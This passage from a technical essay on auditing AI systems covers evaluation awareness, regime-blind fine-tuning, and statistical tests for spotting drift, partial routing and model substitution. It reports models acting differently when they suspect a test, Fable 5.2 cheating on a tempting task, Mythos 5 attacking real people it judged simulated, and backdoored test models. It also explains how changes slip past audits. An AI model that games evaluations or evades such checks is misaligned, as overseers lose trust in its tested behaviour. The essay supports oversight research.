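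As stated, the theorem lets the loss depend on the regime, but its proof holds only if an action has the same loss in both regimes. A command that deletes a dummy database in a test might delete a real one in deployment, so a model that behaved identically in both could have very different risks without any leak.

#### Training the model to ignore the cue

The same paper proposes *regime-blind fine-tuning*, which is meant to remove information about the regime from the model's activations. A small classifier predicts the regime from the last layer's activations. The fine-tuning trains the model both to keep doing its task well and to make the classifier fail. A coefficient α sets the strength of the second objective.

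Santos-Grueiro tested this on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, using stand-ins for test and deployment. One model agreed with false claims when the user was a flat-earther, another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2026, and a third revealed a memorised secret in debug mode. The training could suppress all three behaviours without measurably reducing performance on the chosen tasks.

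The classifier's accuracy was a poor indicator of when the behaviour had disappeared. In the flat-earth case with Qwen, the classifier fell to about chance when α was near 0.5, but the model kept agreeing with false claims until α reached about 1. In the insecure-code case, the behaviour disappeared although the classifier could still detect the year. In some runs, a behaviour disappeared at one value of α and returned at a higher one.

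A more basic obstacle to using the classifier as proof is that its accuracy sets a lower limit on the leak, while the risk bound needs an upper limit. A better classifier might find the cue where this one failed. The last layer's activations also control only the next token, and later tokens can draw on what earlier layers have stored about the prompt. Santos-Grueiro accepts that the method doesn't erase the information and says that it instead makes behaving differently in tests and real use harder for a model to learn. The method also requires the model's weights, so developers can use it but black-box auditors can't.

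### Why a 96% rate of suspicion isn't a leak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one of these tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

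In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

The leak depends on how often the model suspects a test in real use as well as in tests, so a high rate of suspicion in tests doesn't determine the leak by itself. The table shows this for a model that suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests. The last column gives the largest possible gap in behaviour between tests and real use if the model acts only on this suspicion.

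| Suspicion in real use | Leak through the suspicion (nats) | Largest gap in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.153 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 0.510 | 0.91 |
| 0% | 0.608 | 0.96 |

If a model suspected a test equally often in tests and in real use, its suspicion would carry no information about which it was in, and its behaviour in tests could be a fair sample of its behaviour in use. The missing measurement is therefore how often the same model suspects a test when real users give it comparable tasks. AISI tested a version that the public could not yet use, so this could only be measured later or in Anthropic's internal use.

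Equal rates of voiced suspicion wouldn't show that a model can't tell tests from deployment either, because it might respond to cues that its reasoning never mentions. *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) analysed both four models' propensity to distinguish tests from deployment and their ability to do so. The rate of voiced suspicion measures only propensity, but the leak depends on what a model could work out from its observations.

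#### Anthropic's figures

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal state in transcripts from its automated audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

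The 43% and the 96% are compatible, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without letting this affect a choice, and the two organisations also used different tests. Anthropic's measure is more relevant to an auditor because it concerns the model's actions. But cheema objects that Anthropic provides little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. Neither percentage determines the leak without a figure for real use.

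### The same measurement in tests and in real traffic

OpenAI made this comparison for an older model, GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues applied three measures to standard tests, real ChatGPT conversations and their simulated deployment, which continues real conversations with the model under test. For one measure, they gave a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 each whole transcript and asked whether it came from an evaluation. For the other two, automated monitors searched the model's reasoning for signs of awareness of an alignment test and for reasoning about how humans oversee it.

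The table gives results for tests of scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended aims. The last column shows how much information each yes/no result gives about the regime, calculated for equal numbers of tests and real conversations.

| Measure | Scheming tests | Real use | Simulated deployment | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation when asked | 99.99% | 5.38% | 5.12% | 0.59 |
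| Reasoning about oversight | 61.87% | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.28 |
| Voiced awareness of an alignment test | 26.80% | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0.10 |

The voiced awareness contains less than a fifth of the information that the model could extract when asked. The difference was larger in other tests. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 never voiced awareness of an alignment test but classified 99.93% of the transcripts as evaluations.

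Across all the standard tests, the share classified as evaluations was between 98.9% and 100%. Even the lowest figure implies a leak of about 0.56 nats. At that value, the formula √(2I) rules out no gap, and the sharper limit still allows a gap of 0.94. GPT-5.2 therefore has enough information to behave differently in tests, but these results don't show that it does.

The figures probably overstate the problem for a well-designed audit. The classification relied mainly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py. Part of the leak also comes from subject matter, because people's chats with an assistant cover different topics from a mathematics test. To isolate the effect of testing, an auditor would have to compare tests with real requests for the same kind of task. The classifier also read complete transcripts, while a model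 has less information early in a task.

### Which way awareness changes behaviour

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they suspect a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six had lower success rates in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing.

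Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance. Telling it the objective of the evaluation shifted its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. So a model's belief about what a test measures may matter more than its belief that it is being tested.

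In a small experiment, a newer model showed the more familiar pattern of behaving better when told it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced it only from 57% to 53%. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, so the result is relevant to the model that AISI tested.

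The added line made the cue explicit, so the drop of 27 percentage points shows how strongly the model can react to an explicit cue, but not how much it reacts to the subtler cues in an ordinary test. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice chose the wording change that had seemed most revealing in earlier work. The line also mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which may explain why it had an effect when Hsu and Arnesen's plain statement did not.

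The gap between a model's behavior in tests and in real use can go in either direction, so an auditor can't correct a test result by adding a standard margin. The bound on the gap is still valid because it limits the size of the difference in both directions.

#### When the suspicion is wrong

A model can also suspect that it is being tested when its actions affect real people. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

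Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning called the situation a simulation. If the model mistakes real use for a simulation, it will behave badly there too.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation, and test results alone fit both explanations.

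### Making tests look like real use

An outside auditor can't retrain the model, but can try to remove the cues that distinguish a test from real use. Williams and colleagues do this by simulating deployment from real conversations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as evaluations. This difference implies a leak of at least about 0.00002 nats, but a classifier built specifically to tell simulated conversations from real ones might reveal a larger leak.

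Williams and colleagues ran such a comparison for coding agents, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work. An agent's work is hard to simulate because its tools return results that depend on files and online services. The researchers had another model simulate those results, then had a GPT-5.4 classifier pick the real record from each pair. With a basic simulator, the classifier picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original record, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to online services.

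An auditor with access to real traffic could avoid the leak by choosing conversations at random after the system has answered. The model's input could not then depend on the auditor's choice, so *I*(*Z*;*R*) would be zero for the audited responses. But the auditor would need to read private conversations, and would find harmful answers only after users had received them.

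## Systems that change after the audit

Choosing real conversations at random removes the difference between tests and real use, but the result covers only answers the system has already given, and the provider could change the system an hour later. Suppose two providers run the reference policy during an audit, and one of them replaces it with the changed policy that night. Each possible transcript has the same probability with either provider, so the observed divergence between them is zero. The audit therefore sets no limit on how far a later policy could differ, even if the auditor had the weights and every setting. An auditor who expects the system to stay the same has to rely on something else, such as a contract or the provider's past behaviour.

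Outsiders can measure how often a provider's endpoints have changed in the past. Chauvin and colleagues ran their one-token log-probability test every hour for more than four months on 189 endpoints from 10 providers, collecting over 1.7 million responses. They found nine likely changes on 14 endpoints at Fireworks, a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year. The rate was 0.9 at Nebius, with seven changes on 36 endpoints, and 0.8 at Chutes, with 11 on 71. If changes come at random at these rates, an endpoint has about an 11% chance of going a year without one at Fireworks and a 43% chance at Chutes. Some of the changes detected may have been to hardware or software, with effects no user would notice.

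### Sudden changes

An audit assumes that the policy in use is the one it tested. This assumption fails when a provider replaces the policy after the audit, and repeating the audit restores it only for the moment of each test. Regular tests limit how long a lasting change can go unnoticed, but they can miss a temporary one.

The three changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025 were all temporary. In February, the chatbot's search instructions told it to ignore sources that called Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreaders of misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a cofounder of xAI, the company behind Grok, blamed an employee. xAI reversed the change once users reported it, according to The Decoder (2025). On May 14, according to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat, someone altered the prompt without authorisation so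 that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic. Users noticed because the response turned up in replies to unrelated questions, and the problem lasted a few hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. On July 7, an update brought back a set of outdated instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours.

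A short test at a fixed time each day has a two-thirds chance of falling within a 16-hour change, and a weekly test has less than a 10% chance. To detect the July change, the auditor would also have needed suitable prompts. Willison (2025) quotes the Grok account's explanation that the instructions made the chatbot reinforce views from earlier posts in the same thread, including hate speech, so single questions with no thread before them might have revealed little.

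After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts. An auditor can then compare two prompts without sampling any answers, but only if the published prompt is the one in use. One of the lines that the Grok account blamed for the July behaviour told the chatbot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison points out that this line doesn't appear in the history of published prompts.

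### Gradual drift

A provider can also change a system in many small steps. The same premise then fails. Repeated testing helps only if the auditor keeps comparing the system with the original reference.

Suppose the rate of harmful answers rises from 10% to 20% over 100 updates, by 0.1 percentage points each time. The divergence between the original version and the first update is 0.0000055 nats. By Stein's estimate, an auditor comparing these two versions needs more than 800,000 responses to reduce the probability of missing the change to 1%. Comparing the original with the last version takes about 125 responses.

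A cap on the size of each update doesn't prevent drift either. Ten updates, each with a divergence below 0.02 nats, can raise the rate of harmful answers from 10% to 90%. These ten divergences add up to less than 0.2 nats, but the divergence between the first version and the last is 1.76 nats, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference. Ten equal steps in one direction therefore produce far more than ten times the divergence of one step.

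### CUSUM, a running sum of evidence

An auditor who tests continuously needs a rule for deciding when to raise the alarm. The standard one is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial inspection. The auditor starts at $S_0=0$ and updates the sum after each observation $z_t$:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{Q_Z(z_t)}{P_Z(z_t)}\right).$$

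$P_Z$ and $Q_Z$ are again the distributions of observations under the reference policy and the changed policy. The auditor flags the system when the sum reaches a threshold *h*.

While the reference policy is running, the log-ratio is negative on average, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After the change, the sum rises by KL(changed ‖ reference) per observation on average, so it reaches the threshold *h* after about *h* / KL(changed ‖ reference) observations.

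The threshold also controls false alarms. Each time the sum starts again from zero, an unchanged system has a chance of at most $e^{-h}$ of carrying it to *h* before it returns. On average, then, at least $e^h$ fresh starts come before a false alarm, and each takes at least one observation. An auditor who accepts one false alarm per γ observations can set *h* = ln γ, which gives

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln\gamma}{\mathrm{KL}(Q_Z\,\|\,P_Z)}.$$

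In 1971, Gary Lorden proved that no other rule has a substantially shorter worst-case delay when false alarms are rare. For one false alarm per 10,000 observations, the formula gives these delays in the four-response example:

| What the auditor sees | KL(changed ‖ reference), nats | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Full response | 0.331 | 28 |
| Label and noisy marker detector | 0.047 | 196 |
| Safe/harmful label | 0 | never |

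At one query an hour, false alarms would be at least 14 months apart on average. The auditor would detect the change after about 28 hours with full responses, or after about eight days through the noisy detector. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer would increase the delay with full responses only to about 42 hours.

The two policies appear in the opposite order from Stein's lemma because the delay is counted from the change, so the evidence comes from the changed policy's responses. The order matters most when a change introduces something that almost never happened before. In August 2025, one of the faults in Anthropic's Claude models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Suppose such characters normally appear in one answer in a million, and a fault raises this to one in 100. KL(changed ‖ reference) is then 0.082 nats, which gives a delay of about 112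 answers. An auditor who reversed the order would get 0.010 nats and expect a delay of about 917 answers.

The threshold ln γ is conservative, especially when each observation provides little evidence. With the noisy marker detector, it would give a false alarm only about once in 300,000 observations. An auditor who can simulate the reference policy could lower the threshold until false alarms occur once in 10,000 observations, which would reduce the detection delay to roughly 110 observations.

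CUSUM has a more serious weakness, which is that the auditor must specify the changed policy in advance. If the system switches to some other policy whose observations have distribution $R_Z$, the average step of the sum is

$$\mathrm{KL}(R_Z\,\|\,P_Z)-\mathrm{KL}(R_Z\,\|\,Q_Z).$$

The sum therefore rises steadily only if the new policy is closer to the policy the auditor specified than to the reference. For example, an auditor who tests for a drop in how often a marker appears would get no alarm if the system began to put the marker in every safe answer.

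### A test that learns what to look for

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that doesn't require a guess about the changed policy. The auditor sends each prompt to the baseline model and the current one, and a grader scores each response from 0 to 1 for one behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network φ converts each score into a number between −*q* and *q*, where *q* is below ½.

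The test works like a series of bets that the two models differ. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each prompt by

$$B_t=\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

where $b_t$ is the baseline model's score, $b'_t$ is the current model's score and ε is the tolerance. The network then trains on all the scores so far, to make the next bet more profitable. The auditor flags the system when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

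Richter and colleagues define the distance between two score distributions as the largest average difference in φ that any network of the chosen type can produce. If the distance is at most ε, the average of $B_t$ is at most (1 + ε)/$e^\varepsilon$, which never exceeds 1, so the wealth can't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. The auditor can therefore check the result after every prompt and stop at any point without raising the false-alarm rate. If the distance is larger than ε and the network learns well enough, the test eventually flags the change with probability 1.

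Richter and colleagues first tried the test with a tolerance of zero. They trained three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, to lose their safety behaviour, and tested ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

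An auditor who accepts harmless updates needs a tolerance above zero, and can set it by measuring a change they consider acceptable. For example, changing the sampling settings moved Llama's toxicity scores by a distance of 0.0038. With that tolerance, the test still detected all five versions of Llama that the researchers had trained on other tasks, such as mathematics and translation. In a separate test of translation quality, they set the tolerance to the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama from a model built for many languages in nearly every run, after only 100 prompts.

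The method is better suited to a check on a chosen date than to months of monitoring. With ε = 0.0038, if nothing has changed, the logarithm of the wealth falls by an average of at least 0.0038 per prompt, or at least 38 over 10,000 prompts. After a real change, the auditor would have to win all of this back before the test could raise an alarm. CUSUM avoids the problem because its sum never drops below zero. Starting a new test every week also avoids it, but 52 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

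#### Shifts that leave the score unchanged

A toxicity score, like the safe/harmful label, would miss a change in the hidden marker. It would probably also have missed the February instruction to Grok, since leaving out certain sources doesn't necessarily make an answer more toxic.

Pooling the scores from all prompts can also hide changes that cancel out, as a benchmark total does. If an update made a model harsher about one religion and milder about another by the same amount, the pooled distribution could stay the same. The auditor could detect this update by testing each group of prompts separately, but would have to think of the groups first.

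Richter and colleagues say their test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger. The test also requires a usable score, and they say that measuring whether a model deceives or hides its abilities is an open problem.

### Faults that affect some of the requests

A provider can also divide requests among different models, or among servers with different settings. If each receives a constant share at random, the whole system still has a single policy, a mixture of the individual ones, and auditing it need not violate any premise. If the division begins after the audit, repeated testing can detect it, but the signal is much weaker than for a complete change. Suppose the changed policy in the four-response example starts to answer 16% of requests. The divergence from the reference falls from 0.331 to 0.0074 nats, and the estimated CUSUM delay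 rises from 28 responses to about 1,250. If the threshold were lowered until false alarms reached the permitted rate, the delay would still be around 460 responses.

In August 2025, a fault of this kind affected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests were misrouted to servers configured for much longer inputs, according to McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4. Detailed reports from users helped the company identify and isolate the faults, according to its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025).

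Once a request had gone to one of the wrong servers, its follow-ups usually went there too. If every conversation had stayed where it started, an auditor who used a single conversation at the peak would have had an 84% chance of never encountering the fault, however many questions they asked. With 20 conversations, the chance of encountering it at least once would have been 97% at the peak but only 15% in early August. Comparing whole conversations would have worked better than pooling the answers, because a misrouted conversation consists almost entirely of affected answers.

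The results would also have depended on where the auditor bought access. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. An auditor who used Vertex AI could have accurately reported finding no problem there while users of Anthropic's own service were getting worse answers.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't pick up the decline users reported. According to McAllister, one reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Grading only the final answer misses such a mistake, although the full text would still contain it. Two more faults appeared on August 25 and 26, with different symptoms on different platforms, so no single cause was apparent from the complaints. One fault came and went depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic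 responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, again reported worse answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the reports to three separate changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it introduced a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the change deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, which made the model forgetful. On April 16, the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code.

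None of this affected the API, through which other companies' software reaches the models, so an auditor who tested the same models there would have found nothing wrong. Even inside Claude Code, an audit that used only fresh sessions would have missed the bug, because none of its prompts would have followed an hour of inactivity. Such an audit doesn't satisfy the premise about prompts, even if it is repeated every day. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first either.

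### Routing by topic

The content of a request can also determine which model answers it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it added classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and requests aimed at copying the model's abilities. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests. Anthropic estimated that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions, and it told users each time, unlike a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model.

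A fixed routing rule is part of the system's policy, so it need not violate any premise. But the results depend heavily on which prompts the auditor chooses. An auditor who asked Fable 5 about viruses in June was mostly testing Opus 4.8. The 5% figure would also have misled a biologist, because Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked.

The rule then changed twice in two months while the product kept its name. Anthropic suspended access on June 12 because of US export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return on July 1 with a new classifier, which flagged harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update on August 7 reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. By then, Opus 5 was the model that took over biology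 questions. An auditor who tested the system in June would have had to retest it after each update, even if Fable 5's weights had stayed the same.

Each switched response is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it, so an auditor can monitor the rule by counting labels. This takes far fewer requests with prompts that often trigger a switch. With one false alarm allowed per 10,000 observations, CUSUM would take about 800 requests to detect an update that lowers the rate of switches on ordinary requests from 2% to 0.3%. It would take about six on harmless biology questions, where the same update might lower the rate from 90% to 13.5%.

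The auditor also has to reproduce the context of a user's question. Anthropic says on its help page that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results. Fable 5 might therefore answer a question that an auditor sends without any context, while the same question might go to Opus if a user attaches a folder of laboratory notes.

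## Why real auditors detect less than the bound allows

Even an auditor who asks the right questions in the right context will usually detect less than the data processing inequality allows. The inequality limits even an ideal auditor, who knows the reference policy and the changed policy exactly and can carry out any calculation on the responses. Real auditors know at most one of the two policies, often only roughly, and have limited computing power. Unlike discarded divergence, the evidence they miss for these reasons did reach them, and a better method could recover some of it.

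### Several honest policies instead of one

Honest providers choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, so the auditor has to test a *composite null*, the hypothesis that the system runs one of a set of legitimate policies. To avoid false accusations, the auditor has to keep the false-alarm rate low for every policy in the set.

This can mean that the auditor needs many more answers. In the four-response example, flagging the system when five or fewer of 21 answers carry the marker keeps false alarms below 5% and misses below 1%. Suppose some honest providers use a setting that lowers the marker's share of safe answers from 50% to 20%. The same rule would flag them 84% of the time. To get their false-alarm rate below 5%, the auditor can flag only systems that never show the marker in 21 answers, and power drops from over 99% to 14%. Reducing misses to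 1% again takes about 220 answers.

If $\mathcal P$ is the set of legitimate policies, the divergence in Stein's lemma becomes

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathrm{KL}(P_Z\,\|\,Q_Z),$$

the divergence from the legitimate policy that is hardest to tell from the changed one. Lami (2025), in *A doubly composite Chernoff-Stein lemma and its applications*, credits this result to Sanov. In the example, the minimum is 0.040 nats, compared with 0.460 for the original reference policy.

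The set of legitimate policies grows if an honest provider may use different settings for different requests. Lami's survey of earlier results includes this case, where every random mixture of legitimate policies also counts as legitimate. Suppose the permitted settings put the marker in either 50% or 5% of safe answers. If each provider sticks to one setting, the smallest divergence from the changed policy is 0.015 nats, and by Stein's estimate about 300 answers reduce the miss probability to 1%. But a provider that uses the 50% setting for one request in nine, and the 5% setting for the rest, puts the marker in 10% of safe answers, just as the changed policy does. The divergence is then zero, and no test can distinguish the two.

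### Two tests against a single reference

The ideal test adds up log-ratios, which an auditor can't compute without knowing the changed policy. Most practical tests instead check whether the endpoint's responses look like typical responses from the reference.

Gao and colleagues call their version *model equality testing*. It measures the similarity *k* of two responses to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they match. If *r* and *r*′ are reference responses and *s* and *s*′ come from the endpoint, the test estimates

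$$\mathbb E[k(r,r')]+\mathbb E[k(s,s')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(r,s)].$$

This quantity, the maximum mean discrepancy, is zero if the two policies are the same. It is large if responses from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble responses from the other source.

Counting the positions where responses match can miss some differences entirely. A test that checks only for identical responses would eventually detect any difference, but it needs far too many samples. If a model has a million equally likely responses and the auditor collects 100 from each side, the chance that any two of the 200 are identical is only about 2%. Without a match, the test can't distinguish the two sides, while an auditor who knew both policies could compute a log-ratio for every response. With about ten responses to each of 25 prompts, the position-counting test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized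 and watermarked models, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one response per prompt from the endpoint, but the auditor must have a copy of the model. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor generates 100 responses with that copy. The auditor scores every response by how far down the model's list of likely next tokens its tokens were, then finds the position of the endpoint's score among the 100 reference scores. If the endpoint runs the reference policy, every position is equally likely, so over many prompts the positions should be spread evenly. A standard statistical test measures how uneven they are.

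Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests answered by a substitute from 0 to 100% and averaged the power over all shares. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit copies of three small models, and between 0.05 and 0.13 for 8-bit copies, which are closer to the originals. For hidden system prompts meant to override a model's safety training, it was between 0.86 and 0.90.

These figures are for an auditor who knows the provider's settings. The rank-based test also flags changes in temperature and in the cutoff for unlikely tokens. Zhu and colleagues consider this useful, and it is if the user chose those settings, but it produces false accusations if the provider is free to choose them. Even a trivial difference can cause one. Model equality testing flagged a Mistral endpoint in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each response. When Zhu and colleagues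 put the space back, the test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

Gao and colleagues surveyed 31 endpoints, comparing each with the Llama weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. To allow for some legitimate variation, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. An endpoint serving those weights at either precision matches one of the references, so the rule controls false alarms, though it reduces the test's power somewhat. Eleven endpoints failed under this more lenient rule.

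For closed models, an auditor can use the official service as the reference. Zhang and colleagues did this with model equality testing, and one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both failed the test on mathematics and science questions. They warn that passing wouldn't prove a reseller is faithful, because the test covers only the responses it samples.

### Mixing in a small share of another model

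Substitution is harder to detect when the cheaper model answers only some of the requests. If it answers a random share ρ, users face the policy

$$(1-\rho)\,P+\rho\,Q.$$

The table shows what happens in the four-response example when the changed policy answers only part of the traffic.

| Share answered by the changed policy | Policy divergence (nats) | Stein estimate for 1% misses |
|---|---|---|
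| 100% | 0.460 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.078 | 59 |
| 25% | 0.018 | about 250 |
| 10% | 0.0029 | about 1,600 |
| 5% | 0.0007 | about 6,400 |

For small shares, the divergence shrinks with the square of the share, because halving the share roughly halves both each response's change in probability and its log-ratio.

Cai and colleagues saw the effect in an experiment with 70-billion-parameter Llama models. When a quantized copy supplied 20% of the responses, the power of model equality testing fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, so the test was no better than flagging one provider in 20 at random.

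Partial substitution is easier to detect if the substitute writes responses that the reference model would almost never write. If the two models have no responses in common, the divergence is −ln(1 − ρ), where ρ is the substitute's share of responses, and it shrinks only in proportion to that share. At 10%, the divergence is 0.105 nats, and an auditor who samples 44 responses has a 1% chance of missing the substitution, which happens only if the substitute wrote none of them. An auditor looking for partial substitution should therefore look for individual responses that the reference model would be unlikely to write, rather than a small shift in the average, which is hard to detect.

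### Counting the responses that don't fit

*API-TAIL* combines this approach with a composite null. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights to measure how surprising each returned response is.

The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. For the token at position *t*, let $s_t(T)$ be its surprisal under the advertised model at temperature *T*. Let $H_t(T)$ and $\sigma_t^2(T)$ be the mean and variance that the surprisal would have if the model itself had drawn the token. The score of a response is

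$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t\big(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

Suppose a response has 30 tokens, and at each position the advertised model's own choices have a mean surprisal of 1 nat with a standard deviation of 1.2. The expected total is 30 nats, with a standard deviation of about 6.6. A response totaling 54 nats has a score of 3.65, so the advertised model would rarely have written it.

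An honest provider's unusual settings can also raise the scores, but they tend to raise them across the whole batch. The auditor tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the one that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero. This removes most of the shared shift. Responses from a different model still stand out, and the auditor counts the responses with scores above 3.

The auditor sets a threshold for the number of outliers by repeating the procedure on responses that the advertised model generates under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time, then uses the largest of these counts as the threshold. If scores followed a normal distribution exactly, an honest batch of 200 would contain 0.27 outliers on average. The actual thresholds were between 5 and 8, mainly because temperature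 alone can't reproduce the effects of penalties and system prompts. A substitute that answers 10% of 200 requests writes about 20 responses, and about eight of those must be outliers to exceed a threshold of 7.

#### Results on honest and dishonest endpoints

The evaluation used 26 honest endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, below the preset limit of 10%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the median power across the 16 settings was 0.99, and only three had power below 0.69.

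In those three cases, the substitute was the previous release of Qwen, and power was 0.33, 0.42 and 0.00. Doubling the number of requests raised the first two to 0.62 and 0.71 but left the third at zero. In the third case, the older release ran on its developer's own platform and wrote long responses, and power was only 0.07 even when it answered a quarter of the requests. When another provider ran the same release, also with long responses and 10% substitution, power was 0.69, so a substitute's settings can matter as much as its weights.

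These dishonest endpoints were simulations. The substitute's responses were real, but the researchers generated the rest themselves with default settings. A real provider that combined substitution with unusual settings might be easier or harder to catch.

The researchers also calibrated the two earlier tests against the same legitimate configurations. With short responses, 200 requests and 10% substitution, both tests had zero power for both models. The researchers had to adapt the tests, and they gave model equality testing only two responses per prompt. In a separate check on Qwen with the usual ten responses per prompt, model equality testing still had zero power, even at 25% substitution.

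This is consistent with the earlier successes against a single reference. Both tests are sensitive to honest changes in settings, so their thresholds must be high enough to accept even the most unusual legitimate configuration. That makes them too high for a small share of substituted responses to exceed. On the real honest endpoints, both tests raised false alarms at most 0.5% of the time, so the thresholds were much higher than necessary for those providers.

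*API-TAIL* reduces each response to a yes or no, which by the data processing inequality cannot increase the divergence from any one honest policy. It still does better than the other tests because much of what it discards is variation among honest providers. With the temperature fixed at 1, its power fell to zero in three of the four main comparisons.

#### Deciding what counts as honest

The auditor must also decide which configurations belong in the set. When the researchers left out repetition and presence penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short responses. Including them solved the problem. The test also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones. Whether these were false alarms depends on whether a provider may add such a prompt, which is not a statistical question.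 A broader set protects more honest providers but makes dishonest ones harder to detect.

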